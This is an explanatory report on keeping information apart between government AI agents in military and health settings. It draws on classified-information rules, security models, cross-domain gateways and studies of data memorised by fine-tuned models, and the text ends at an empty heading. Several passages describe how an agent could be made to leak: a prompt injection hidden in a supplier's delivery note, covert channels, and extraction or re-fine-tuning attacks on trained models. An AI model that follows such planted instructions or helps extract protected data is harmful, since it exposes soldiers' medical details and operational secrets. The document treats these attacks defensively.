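# Keeping Information Separate Between Government AI Agents

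## What is being kept apart when governments use AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model that is connected to tools and data and takes several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. If a supply clerk asks an agent why a shipment is late, it can look up the order, query the carrier's records, compare the dates and draft an email to the depot. Governments have begun to use agents in intelligence, logistics, health and administration. Each of these is a government function, meaning an area of state work with its own purpose, data and access rules. For example, army doctors hold diagnoses that supply officers should not read, and military planners hold dates and locations that almost nobody should see before an operation begins.

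Governments kept functions apart long before AI, using clearances and compartments for secrets, separate computer networks, and privacy law for medical and tax records. Agents strain these arrangements because agencies buy models from the same few companies and often run them on one platform, so functions that once had separate staff and filing systems now have parts in common. Keeping information separate between agents means identifying those shared parts and making sure that information from one function does not reach another where it is not needed.

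### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model, which takes in text and writes text. A platform, made up of software and servers, does everything else. The platform puts together the standing instructions, the user's request and any relevant documents, and sends them to the model. The model writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a database search. If it requests a search, the platform runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

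A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so two agencies can run the same model without either one's data reaching the other through it. But if a developer trains the model further on one agency's files, traces of those files can remain in the weights and reach every agent that uses the retrained model, which is why plans to train models on classified data matter.

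Context is the text a model processes when it writes its next output, including instructions, documents and tool results. An operator's instruction, a medical record and a web page arrive as one continuous text, and any part of it can affect the output. Separate sessions normally have separate contexts, so two functions share a context only when a person or tool brings documents from both into the same session.

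Tools let an agent search databases, open files, send messages and run code. The permissions attached to those tools determine what the agent can reach, and they usually come from a user's account or a service account. Two agents share a tool when both can search the same database or write to the same mailbox. One agent can also serve as a tool for another, answering its questions by message.

Memory is information an agent stores in one session and can retrieve in a later one. It usually sits outside the model, in a file or database. When a new session starts, the platform looks for stored entries that seem relevant and copies them into the context. If the platform searches the same store for two agents, notes from one agent's work can appear in the other's context.

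The platform holds the logs, the user accounts, the search indexes and the administrators' controls. Two agents that run on the same platform share all of these, even if their models come from rival companies.

Commercial products bundle these parts under other names. GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, offers file uploads, retrieval from users' documents, web search and persistent chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). In the terms above, these are context, tools and memory. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes an official description of the Grok service on the same platform, which says it has persistent projects and reusable playbooks that "capture and scale institutional knowledge". That is probably a benefit for most offices, but a playbook that one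 office writes and another runs is also shared memory, so the second office receives whatever information the first put into it.

### How far deployment has gone

GenAI.mil belongs to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War. The platform opened on 9 December 2025 with one service, Google's Gemini for Government, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), a release from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The reported number of users rose from 1.2 million in April 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026) to 1.6 million in late June (CDAO, 2026) and 1.7 million at the start of September (Fortune, 2026), out of a workforce of about three million.

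The most recent user counts are hard to reconcile. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, who on 22 September still put the platform's all-time user count at 1.7 million, with about half a million of those people using AI nearly every day. Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's all-time count. Mazol may have been repeating the August count.

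Counts of agents are even less reliable. Harper cites an official's April figure of 100,000. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, released in early May, gives "hundreds of thousands" after five months of operation. Yet in September an official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that GenAI.mil had no programming interface, could not work inside an email inbox, and gave the official no way to build agents. Most likely, many of the agents in the official counts are saved instructions with some files attached, and far fewer can act across several systems. Access may also vary between offices. Either way, the number of agents is a poor guide to how much information they can move.

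On 31 August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal. All three are approved for Impact Level 5, which Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes as the highest authorisation for environments that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Such data is officially called controlled unclassified information (CUI). According to the Department of War release on the ChatGPT version, it is intended for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

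An impact level shows that a hosting environment is secure enough for CUI, but not whether logistics staff can reach the health staff's CUI on the same servers. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) says that data on the platform stays inside the government environment and does not train the company's public or commercial models. That assurance covers the government as a whole, so keeping data separate between functions inside it requires some other protection.

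AI is also moving onto classified networks. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Level 6 covers information up to secret, and Level 7 is for more tightly restricted data. Mazol said in September that the department intends to put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and into special access programmes, which admit only named people.

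Vincent's September report describes commercial models already in use in classified systems, including the Maven Smart System, military software from Palantir. These systems ran on Anthropic's models until Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, a dispute now before the courts. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September. He also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", because a sole supplier might fall behind its rivals. His remark matters for separation because it confirms that a great deal of classified work relied on one company's model.

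*Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026) reports that all 18 US intelligence agencies also use a common platform, Osiris, which the CIA built and which summarises large volumes of openly available material. CDAO has started a project called Agent Network with the military's Indo-Pacific Command and plans to field the project's first targeting agents within a year. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced a pilot in October that will use AI to manage classification itself. If the pilot succeeds, AI will both handle restricted documents and help run the process that restricts them.

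The clearest case outside the United States is the English health service. Microsoft (2026) announced in June that NHS England would give the Copilot assistant to 505,000 clinicians and support staff, with 200,000 users due in the first six months. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* lists the tasks staff will use it for, such as drafting documents and analysing data. The agreement also lets NHS England build agents centrally, and individual trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals, can build their own for complaints, freedom of information requests or financial analysis. Complaints about hospitals often contain a lot of clinical detail, and freedom of information requests are meant to make documents public, so there is good reason to keep the agents that handle them well apart. Microsoft promises that its Agent 365 product will keep every agent secure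 and within policy, but offers no measurements. NHS England is also supporting a national rollout of other AI tools that handle patient data directly, by recording conversations between patients and staff.

### Three agents and one operation

Suppose an army is preparing to send a battalion of 600 soldiers abroad and uses AI agents for some of the ordinary work. A health agent reads the soldiers' medical records and books the checks they need before travel. A logistics agent handles orders for malaria pills and cold-weather kit. An intelligence agent reads the plan for the operation. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, lists similar logistics tasks, such as reconciling supply updates and drafting transport requirements, among the possible uses of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

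| Agent | Data it works with | What it may receive from the others | Harm if its data reaches the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Medical records of named soldiers | The date by which the battalion must be fit, and the diseases to guard against | Colleagues or commanders learn a soldier's diagnosis |
| Logistics | Orders, quantities, delivery dates and addresses | The number of doses of each drug, and the clothing sizes | An outsider can estimate the size, timing and climate of a deployment |
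| Intelligence | The place, date and purpose of the operation | How many soldiers are fit, and whether the supplies have arrived | An enemy prepares, and soldiers die |

The third column is there because the operation would stop if the agents could share nothing. Doctors do not give mefloquine, a malaria drug, to people with a history of depression. The logistics agent therefore needs some information derived from psychiatric records, such as totals of 560 courses of mefloquine and 40 of another drug, but it does not need the 40 names. If the health agent sends a list of names with a drug beside each, anyone in the supply chain who knows about this restriction has reason to suspect that 40 identifiable people have a psychiatric history. Some of these guesses would be wrong, since there are other reasons to avoid mefloquine, but that would do little to help the soldiers concerned.

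Medical records could also reach the intelligence agent, where they might seem useful for judging which soldiers are a security risk. The harm would extend beyond the people whose records were shared, because soldiers who believe that medical records are used in security decisions have a good reason to hide their symptoms.

The plan is the most dangerous item to leak, but in one respect the easiest to protect, because it would normally sit on a classified network that the other two agents cannot reach. The health and logistics agents may have no such barrier between them, because medical details and supply orders can both count as CUI and both agents could run on the same Level 5 platform.

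The plan can also leak without anyone opening it. An order for malaria pills is consistent with deployment to many parts of the world, and so is an order for cold-weather kit. Orders for both, for the same 600 people and the same delivery date, point to high ground in a malarial region, and a given army is likely to go to few such places. If one battalion also has a rush of medical appointments in one week, a reader can infer the unit, the approximate date and a short list of destinations. Combining individually harmless facts into a sensitive one is called aggregation. An agent with access to both supply and medical records could do this while answering a routine question about stock levels.

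### Routes and causes

Facts can pass between these three agents by four routes, which follow from the parts that agents share.

- Through a shared model, if someone trains it on one function's data and then deploys the same weights in another. A model trained on the battalion's medical notes might reproduce a detail from them for a supply clerk.
- Through shared tools and messages. The logistics agent searches a database that also holds clinic appointments, or asks the health agent a question and gets too full an answer.
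- Through shared memory. The health agent saves a note about the 40 soldiers, and weeks later the platform retrieves it for the logistics agent because both jobs concern malaria drugs.
- Through a shared vendor. One company hosts all three agents, and its logs, support staff or administrator accounts give access to every one of them, even if the agents have no tool or memory in common.

The routes can overlap, since one vendor may well supply both the model and the memory store. It still helps to distinguish them, because closing one leaves the others open. If an agency buys a separate copy of the model for each function but all the copies search the same database, information can still pass between functions through that database.

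The cause of a disclosure is separate from the route the information takes. It may be an honest error, by a person who sets a permission wrongly or by an agent that puts more in a message than the task required. It may be an attack such as prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in data and follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a supplier's delivery note could contain hidden text telling the logistics agent to look up the battalion's appointments and include them in its reply. Or the cause may be authorised but excessive access, where nobody has tricked the agent but its permission to read the appointments was wider than its job required.

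Each cause needs a different remedy. A safeguard that catches 99 errors in 100 works well against carelessness but poorly against an attacker who can send the delivery note a thousand times with small changes. Neither kind of checking catches excessive access, because the rules allow every query and the logs look normal. Someone has to notice that the rules grant too much access, and people seldom check for that while the system works.

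## How do governments keep information in compartments?

Governments first developed their methods for separating secrets around paper files and the people who read them. Computers later required a second set of rules for programs, which security engineers trusted much less than people. An AI agent is a program that does work a cleared official used to do, so it matters a good deal which set of rules an agency applies to it.

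### Rules for people and documents

In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules. It defines three levels of classified information by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage for confidential, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. A clearance is a decision about the highest level a person is eligible to see. Someone with a secret clearance has passed the checks for secret and confidential material.

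A clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to read a particular file. Under the order, the reader must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means an official has determined that the reader requires the specific information for a lawful government task. Anderson (2020), in *Multilevel security*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, complains that company policies often restrict data to people with a "need-to-know" but don't say who decides this or how. The same omission can occur when an administrator connects an agent to a database. Granting that access is a single need-to-know decision that covers every query the agent will ever run.

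A compartment is a named body of information open only to people or systems specifically admitted to it, whatever their clearance. Officials attach one or more codewords to a file, and a reader needs authorisation for each one. Some codewords cover a single military operation or intelligence source, and only users named on a list may read those files. Special access programmes are stricter compartments. Normally only six senior US officials and their principal deputies can create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules are too weak to protect it.

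Originator control lets the agency that produced a piece of information restrict who else receives it. An agency that receives classified information may normally pass it to another without asking, as long as the new readers meet the conditions for access. The originator can prevent this by marking the material as needing its permission. The White House order counts the whole Department of Defense as one agency for this purpose, though separate directives cover intelligence sources and methods. If the battalion in the earlier example were American, its health, logistics and planning offices would all belong to that one agency, so the rule would do little to restrict sharing between them.

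Portion marking separates information within a document. The agency that writes the document must show which parts are classified and at what level, so that a reader can take an unclassified paragraph out of a secret report. Anyone who summarises or paraphrases classified material must carry the markings forward, list the sources if there are several, and put their name or personal identifier on the result. The order calls this derivative classification, and its definition includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified. A summary that an agent writes from secret files seems to fit that definition.

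Portion marking works best when the writer knows where each sentence came from. But a model can draw on its whole context for every word, so it is hard to show that the secret parts did not influence a given paragraph. The cautious approach is to mark the entire summary as highly as the most sensitive material in the context, which loses much of the benefit of portion marking.

Health records don't fit neatly into this system. A separate 2010 White House order covers controlled unclassified information, including privacy-related material, and excludes classified information. Privacy law adds further conditions. Treating medical records as a compartment therefore simplifies the real marking rules, but it allows one model to describe all three of the battalion's agents.

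### Rules for programs

The paper rules made early computers tiresome to use. Anderson recounts how Paul Karger, who worked for the US Air Force, had to log off from a confidential system, walk across a yard to another hut, show a pass to an armed guard and log on to a secret system more than a dozen times a day. People wanted one machine for several classification levels, but they worried about Trojan horses, which are programs that do something useful while secretly doing something else. If an officer with a secret clearance ran one, the program would have the officer's access and could copy secret files to a place where an outsider could read them, even though the officer had followed the rules.

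Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began to publish the model that became the standard answer. In it, every program and every file has a label made up of a level, *l*, and a set of compartments, *C*. One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments:

(l₁, C₁) dominates (l₂, C₂) exactly when l₁ ≥ l₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

Two rules follow.

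- **No read up:** a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's label.
- **No write down:** a program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's label.

Anderson regards the "no write down" rule as the critical innovation. A Trojan horse running at the secret level can still read secret files, but everything it writes stays at secret or above, which the outsider who planted it can't read. This works even if nobody detects the Trojan horse. The same reasoning applies to prompt injection. If the platform enforces the rule outside the model, hidden text in a supplier's delivery note can change what an agent tries to send, but not which recipients the agent can reach.

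The rules are severe when applied to the battalion. Let "Controlled" be a level below Secret for sensitive unclassified data. The health agent's label is (Controlled, {Health}) and the logistics agent's is (Controlled, {Supply}). The intelligence agent's is (Secret, {Plan, Supply}), because planners need to follow deliveries. A message counts as a write to its recipient.

| Message | Do the rules allow it? |
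|---|---|
| Logistics to intelligence: the supplies have arrived | Yes. Secret is above Controlled, and {Plan, Supply} contains {Supply} |
| Intelligence to logistics: the delivery date | No. The message would go down a level |
| Intelligence to health: the date by which the battalion must be fit | No. The message would go down a level, and the health agent is outside both of the sender's compartments |
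| Health to logistics: the number of doses of each drug | No. The level is the same, but neither set of compartments contains the other |
| Health to intelligence: how many soldiers are fit | No. The intelligence agent is outside the Health compartment |

The operation needs all five messages, but the rules allow only one. Admitting the intelligence agent to the Health compartment would let it receive the number of fit soldiers, but would also let it read every diagnosis. The planners need an exception for that single number. The model allows exceptions through trusted subjects, which are programs exempt from the "no write down" rule. Anderson's example is a word processor that helps an analyst edit a top secret document down to secret. Four of the five messages here would depend on such a program, but the model doesn't specify how to protect it or what it should release.

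Bell and LaPadula's rules also allow a proof by induction that if a system starts in a secure state and every step obeys the rules, every later state is secure. The computer scientist John McLean showed how little this can guarantee by describing System Z, which follows the rules but lets a user ask the administrator to lower the label on any file temporarily. Users with the lowest clearance can then read everything. David Bell objected that the model did not permit label changes, and McLean answered that it did not explicitly forbid them. Designers now add a condition, called tranquility, that rules out label changes that would violate the security policy. An agency that let an AI agent lower labels on request would be building something close to System Z. The Pentagon's pilot of AI for managing classification could run into this problem if the AI gains the power to change labels as well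 as suggest them.

Labels can also become more restrictive as a session goes on. A session that reads one file marked Secret Crypto and another marked Secret Nuclear will mark everything it writes afterwards as Secret Crypto Nuclear. Anderson warns that without care, everything ends up in the highest compartment, or the system breaks into thousands of tiny compartments that cannot communicate. An agent that works through many files in one session would have the same problem.

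### One machine or many

Some computers that hold secrets do not need these rules because every user may see everything on them. Security officials came to distinguish four modes of operation, based on how much of a computer's data all its users may see.

| Mode | Every user has clearance for | Every user has formal admission to | Every user has a need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | All the data | All the data | All the data |
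| System high | All the data | All the data | Some of it |
| Compartmented | All the data | Some of it | Some of it |
| Multilevel | Some of it | Some of it | Some of it |

The more users' access rights differ, the more the computer has to do to keep information separate. A locked door may be enough for a dedicated system. In multilevel mode, the operating system must keep a user with a secret clearance out of top secret files, so the agency has to trust it with both secret and top secret files.

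GenAI.mil is unclassified, so these modes don't formally apply to it. In practice it looks most like system high, because its users work in an environment approved for controlled information and none of them needs all of that information. Such systems are more tolerable when the users are people, because few people have the time or inclination to read files unrelated to their work. But an agent's search can cover every file its permissions allow and return whatever matches the query, so someone has to design the agent to avoid files unrelated to its task.

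For a long time, governments wanted a single trusted machine that could handle information at every classification level. Anderson estimates that US defence spending on research into these multilevel systems came to several billion dollars between about 1980 and 2005. Most agencies instead ended up with a separate network for each level. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, calls this the standard model. In a 2021 update, the agency reported that Australia had no authorised multilevel systems. Some US defence and intelligence networks do use multilevel products, but on a much smaller scale than backers of the idea expected.

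Offices came to use a separate computer for each level, instead of one multilevel machine, partly because computers became cheap in the 1990s. Multilevel machines also required rewriting most applications, or at least changing them, to handle labels that might change in the middle of a transaction. Trust was probably the hardest problem. A multilevel machine has to keep the right label on every item for as long as the item exists, and one serious fault in the operating system can expose every level at once. It is far easier to confirm that no cable connects two networks than to confirm that a multilevel machine keeps its levels separate.

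Agencies with separate networks pay for duplicate computers and wiring, and their officials can't paste an unclassified paragraph into a secret report until someone has copied it across. Separate networks also keep classification levels apart much better than they keep functions apart. Anderson notes that compartments inside one network usually depend on access permissions that users or administrators can change. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an enclave, meaning a more restricted area within a wider network, relies on the surrounding network for much of its security. The battalion's health and logistics agents, which share a level, would therefore probably be separated only by permissions.

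### Sending a message between networks

Separate networks still have to exchange information. A cross-domain solution is a controlled gateway that inspects and limits what passes between networks of different sensitivity. It blocks everything except what fits rules written in advance. Suppose the intelligence agent, on a secret network, needs to send the logistics agent an order for 600 sets of cold-weather kit, to reach depot 12 by 14 March. The kind of gateway the Directorate describes would handle the order roughly as follows.

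1. **Format check.** The gateway confirms that the sender has permission to use it and compares the message with a schema, which lists every field and the values it may hold. The quantity must be a whole number and the depot must be on a list. Another field gives the classification, and the gateway rejects the message if the receiving network cannot handle that level. The gateway may also rebuild the message in a standard form, which removes hidden data.
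2. **Content filter.** Software searches the text for forbidden words, such as the operation's codeword. Complex files need more work, because one document can contain another. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) describes a gateway called X-ARBITOR that unpacks embedded files layer by layer, controls flows across as many as 22 domains, and uses cryptography to enforce the path through its filters.
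3. **Review.** Someone who knows the subject examines the message and approves its release. For secret and top secret systems, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) requires both an authorised review and a digital signature on whatever leaves. During a manual export, staff must quarantine anything that fails a check.
4. **One-way transfer.** The gateway ends the original network connection and sends the content through a data diode, a device that carries data in only one direction. A reply has to come back by a separate path with its own filters.

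The 2026 guidelines allow "people and systems" to approve exports if the chief information security officer has verified and authorised them, so software could in principle do the reviewing. However, the guidelines' accountability rule covers transfers that human users perform. An agency that let an AI agent approve exports would have to decide for itself who is accountable for a bad export.

A gateway must also be at least as secure as the more sensitive side. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats gateways as having the highest classification of any network they connect. An agent that carries messages between two functions does a gateway's job, so it would make sense to hold it to the same standard. In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asks designers to start from the data flows and their risks, and to place controls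 along the whole path. It rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can do all of a gateway's work.

The order for cold-weather kit is easy to check because the gateway can test every field. If the agent instead writes a paragraph explaining what the depot should prepare and why, the format check can confirm little more than that the message is plain text below a certain length. The classification field is useful only if trusted software fills it in, since the agent might choose the wrong label. The word filter is also much weaker, because a model can describe an operation without using its codeword. It may do so innocently, since rewording is a large part of what models do. The Directorate warned years ago that word filters alone would not stop deliberate leaks.

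Agents can also make human review less reliable. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and can get worse as the data becomes wordier or more frequent. Agents can easily write longer messages and send them more often. At three minutes a message, a reviewer would need 20 hours to check 400 messages, so an office with one reviewer would have to rush or fall behind.

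One-way transfer works as well as before, because a data diode carries data in only one direction, whatever the text contains. If the only link runs up to the secret network, an agent there that follows hidden instructions cannot send the plan back down. Limits on the number and size of messages also remain useful.

It is sensible to make agents fill in forms for traffic going down. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, and some messages will not fit any form. But the five messages in the battalion example consist mostly of numbers, dates and confirmations, and a form is adequate for those.

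### Leaks that pass every check

A covert channel is a path for information that the system's designers never intended. In a classic case, a program at the Secret level fills and empties a shared disk while a program at a lower level monitors the free space, and each change passes one bit. The sequence of items on an order form can also carry hidden information. Eight different items can appear in 8! = 40,320 sequences, so the sequence alone could identify one destination from an agreed list of 40,320 places.

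A gateway can close that channel by sorting the items alphabetically. Free text has no equivalent fix, because a paragraph has too many possible wordings to reduce to one. The Directorate accepts that a gateway handling complex data can reduce the capacity of covert channels but not remove them. A stricter standard from computer science, noninterference, requires that nothing done on the secret side affects what the other side can observe, so it would forbid the order for kit.

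A covert channel usually needs a sender that is trying to leak and a receiver that knows the code, so the risk comes more from spies and compromised agents than from honest mistakes. Aggregation can reveal secrets without anyone intending to leak them. The White House order calls this compilation. It lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and if that association or relationship meets the normal test for classification.

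The battalion's supply orders for malaria pills and cold-weather kit could together meet this test, but a gateway that checks messages one at a time would let both through. Under the order, someone has to notice that the combination is sensitive and mark it, which is realistic when an analyst spends a week compiling a report. An agent may compile facts every time it answers a question from several files, and the combination may exist in its context for only a few seconds, so no official would have a chance to classify it.

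The Chinese Wall model comes closer to handling this, because past access limits future access. David Brewer and Michael Nash published it in 1989 for financial firms, where one consultant might advise two competitors. The model sorts companies into conflict classes. A consultant may start with any oil company, but once he has read its files, he may not open a rival oil company's. He may still open a bank's files, because the bank is in a different class. Another rule restricts writing so that the consultant can't pass one company's secrets to a rival through a third company's files.

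An agency could put a unit's drug orders, clothing orders and clinic appointments in one conflict class and let an agent read only one of them during a job. That would stop a single agent from combining them. If two agents had each read a different set, the platform would also have to control what both could tell a third. Someone must also identify the dangerous combinations in advance. Nobody can list them all, so the model probably works best for a few obviously revealing combinations.

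### Human memory and agent memory

Bell and LaPadula's rules restrict the programs a person runs, but they do not control what the person remembers. No compartment can keep an army doctor who sees patients in the morning from remembering their diagnoses at a supply meeting that afternoon.

Governments tolerate human memory partly because they have no choice, but they also have ways to limit the risk. They vet people before giving them access to secrets, and officials who disclose secrets, even through negligence, can lose their access or their jobs. People also forget most of what they read. A doctor who remembers one soldier's diagnosis probably could not recite 600, and will usually realise that a supply clerk who asks about a named soldier should not get an answer. These safeguards are far from perfect, and Anderson notes that military security has long assumed that most staff are careless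 and some are dishonest.

Most of these limits are missing or much weaker in an agent. A memory store can return a note word for word a year later, to a thousand sessions at once. An agency can punish the official who deployed an agent, but the threat of dismissal does not deter the agent itself. Testing is a kind of vetting, but an agent that passed every test can still follow instructions hidden in a delivery note it reads later. An agent judges who is asking from the text in its context, some of which an attacker may have written.

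One advantage of agents is that a platform can erase their memory. Agencies once tried something similar with computers, called periods processing. Staff connected a machine to a network at one level, did their work, wiped the machine and connected it to a network at another level. Users found this very inconvenient, and it never became common. With an agent, the platform can end the session, discard the context and start a new session with a memory store that belongs only to the next compartment, which should take seconds. This also makes a Chinese Wall easier to run, because a session with no history can begin on either side.

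Starting an agent afresh for each compartment treats it as an untrusted program, much as Bell and LaPadula would have, rather than as a cleared colleague who can keep secrets. This seems safer, at least until someone shows that agents keep secrets reliably. But a fresh start clears only the agent's context and memory. Any traces of files that a developer used for training remain in the weights.

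## Can a shared model carry data from one agency to another?

A shared model can carry data from one agency to another, but only if someone has trained it on the first agency's data, because ordinary use leaves the weights as they were. (Copies of what an agent reads may survive in logs or caches on the shared servers, which is a separate problem.)

In training, a developer gives the model a passage, has it predict each next word, and adjusts the weights to make the actual next word a little more likely. Most of what the model learns is general, such as how army doctors abbreviate. But after "Corporal Hughes was prescribed", the model can predict the next word most reliably by storing the name of Hughes's drug.

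Agencies seldom train a model from scratch. They take a finished model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of their own documents. According to *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning embeds specialist knowledge more effectively than looking up documents as needed. It also costs less to run, because the model needs less text in its context.

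Data that people enter while using a model can later be used for training. If a platform stores conversations and a developer fine-tunes a model on them, a note that a doctor typed in March could be in the weights by June. An agency that wants to keep its data out of a shared model should therefore ask what happens to logs and user feedback as well as files.

### The plan to train on classified data

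In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to have AI companies train military versions of their models on classified information. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the companies would train copies of their models in a secure data centre approved for classified projects. The Pentagon would remain the only owner of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Engadget expected the models to come from OpenAI and xAI.

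The Decoder notes that models had until then been allowed to read classified data but not to learn from it. The plan would put material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights. The Pentagon intended to test the models on unclassified data before using classified data.

A secure building and cleared engineers would protect the data from the public and most of the companies' employees. But Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department shares one model, people inside it without the right clearance could get information from the model that they are not supposed to have. The same risk applies to compartments. A logistics officer and an intelligence analyst may both hold secret clearances, but only one may be entitled to see the reports used to train the model.

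It is not publicly known whether training on classified data has begun. The agreements that Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* were for deploying models on classified networks, which does not require training them on the data held there. In September, Vincent described "military-tuned" models in early use across the department but did not say what data the tuning had used. The phrase could mean anything from a new set of standing instructions to training on secret reports, and the difference is crucial to Mehta's warning.

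### How much fine-tuned models reveal

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often a private detail must appear in the training data before an outsider can extract it. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data for four small models, each with roughly 1 to 2 billion weights. Some details appeared once and others up to 50 times. The attacker could only send text to the model, but knew the words just before each detail and asked the model to complete them.

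The models seldom reproduced details that appeared only once in their training data. After ten appearances, Llama 3.2 1B produced 64% of them and Gemma 2 2B produced 88%. Gemma 3 1B produced almost none after ten appearances but 62% after 50. To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers also trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 details at different frequencies. It produced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten. Guessing strangers' email addresses would not succeed this often, so the models had memorised them.

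A plan for an operation probably names its destination more than ten times, and a soldier's diagnosis may recur in every clinic note. The attack requires the words before the secret, but much of that text is easy to guess because it is printed on standard forms, such as the label next to the diagnosis box.

Noor and colleagues made extraction fairly easy in one respect, because they trained the models to output the private details. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the case of the battalion's health agent. The researchers fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans, using 26,306 discharge reports from a Munich hospital. Names appeared in the reports but not in the plans. The researchers then gave each model the text before a name, plus the name's first letter, and recorded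 how it continued.

Llama 3.2 1B completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it averaged about 46 correct completions over several training runs and reached 91 in one of them, although those 91 involved only 15 different names. Correct completions fell in larger models, from 83 to 48 for an 8-billion-weight Llama and from 90 to 70 for a 12-billion-weight Gemma.

A model "leaked" 83 names from records it had never seen, but many were presumably common German names that any model would guess from the context and a first letter. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that, because models can guess text this way, reproducing training text does not by itself prove memorisation. A fair test also measures how often the model produces comparable text that was not in its training data. By that standard, the evidence of leakage is moderate for the small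 hospital models and mixed for the larger ones.

The two studies also disagree about repetition. How often a name appeared in the hospital records explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the models produced it. Szep and colleagues suggest that context matters more. They found that the models largely ignored names in document headers, which appear often but don't help in writing a follow-up plan. Both results could well be right, because repetition seems to matter a great deal when the detail helps the model do its task and much less when it doesn't. That is a problem for an intelligence model, because its task would involve the place and date of an operation.

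All of these models are much smaller than those on GenAI.mil. Szep and colleagues found that larger models could produce more names even without fine-tuning, but an experiment with a small model can't predict a frontier model's leak rate. An agency would have to test its own model by trying to extract the data, because the usual audit scores are a poor substitute. The best-known kind of score estimates whether a record was in the training set. In Noor and colleagues' tests, one such score did this almost perfectly for several models but was close to useless for predicting which details an attacker could recover.

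### Why suppression is not enough

A developer can limit memorisation during training or try to suppress it afterwards. The main method during training is differential privacy, which limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise. Its guarantee compares two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one example. For any set of possible trained models *S*,

Pr[training on *D* gives a model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on *D′* gives a model in *S*] + δ.

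A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If both are close to zero, training without the example would have produced much the same model, so the model can't reveal much about that example.

With ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered none of the planted details in 9,600 attempts across four models, but this setting also reduced accuracy substantially. On a test with three possible answers, Llama 3.2 1B fell from 79% correct to 47%, and another model fell from 54% to 32%, which is no better than guessing. Gemma 2 2B fell less, from 87% to 74%.

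The zero is encouraging, but the guarantee does not explain it, because the formula protects only one example. If 50 examples contain the same phone number, the ε for that number can grow to 50 × 5 = 250, and e^250 is so large that the formula rules out nothing. Bhatt and colleagues make the same objection about organisations in general. An organisation's secrets tend to be spread across many related documents, and protecting the whole group would take so much noise that the model would be useless. A deployment plan has this problem because its details are repeated in annexes, drafts and emails.

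Suppressing memorised data after training can appear to work better than differential privacy. Szep and colleagues trained models to prefer text with the names masked out, which cut the 8-billion-weight Llama's correct completions from 48 to 3. With differential privacy, the same model still made 50, although some of those may have been lucky guesses, which adding noise can't prevent. In their repeated runs on the smallest model, even the best methods cut direct memorisation by only about 40%.

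Suppressed data may still be in the model's weights. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and got it to reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Chat models normally do not repeat such text when asked. This suggests that if one agency trains a model on its files and suppresses the sensitive parts, a second agency could unintentionally undo the suppression by fine-tuning the same model on harmless documents of its own.

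### A rule for who may use a trained model

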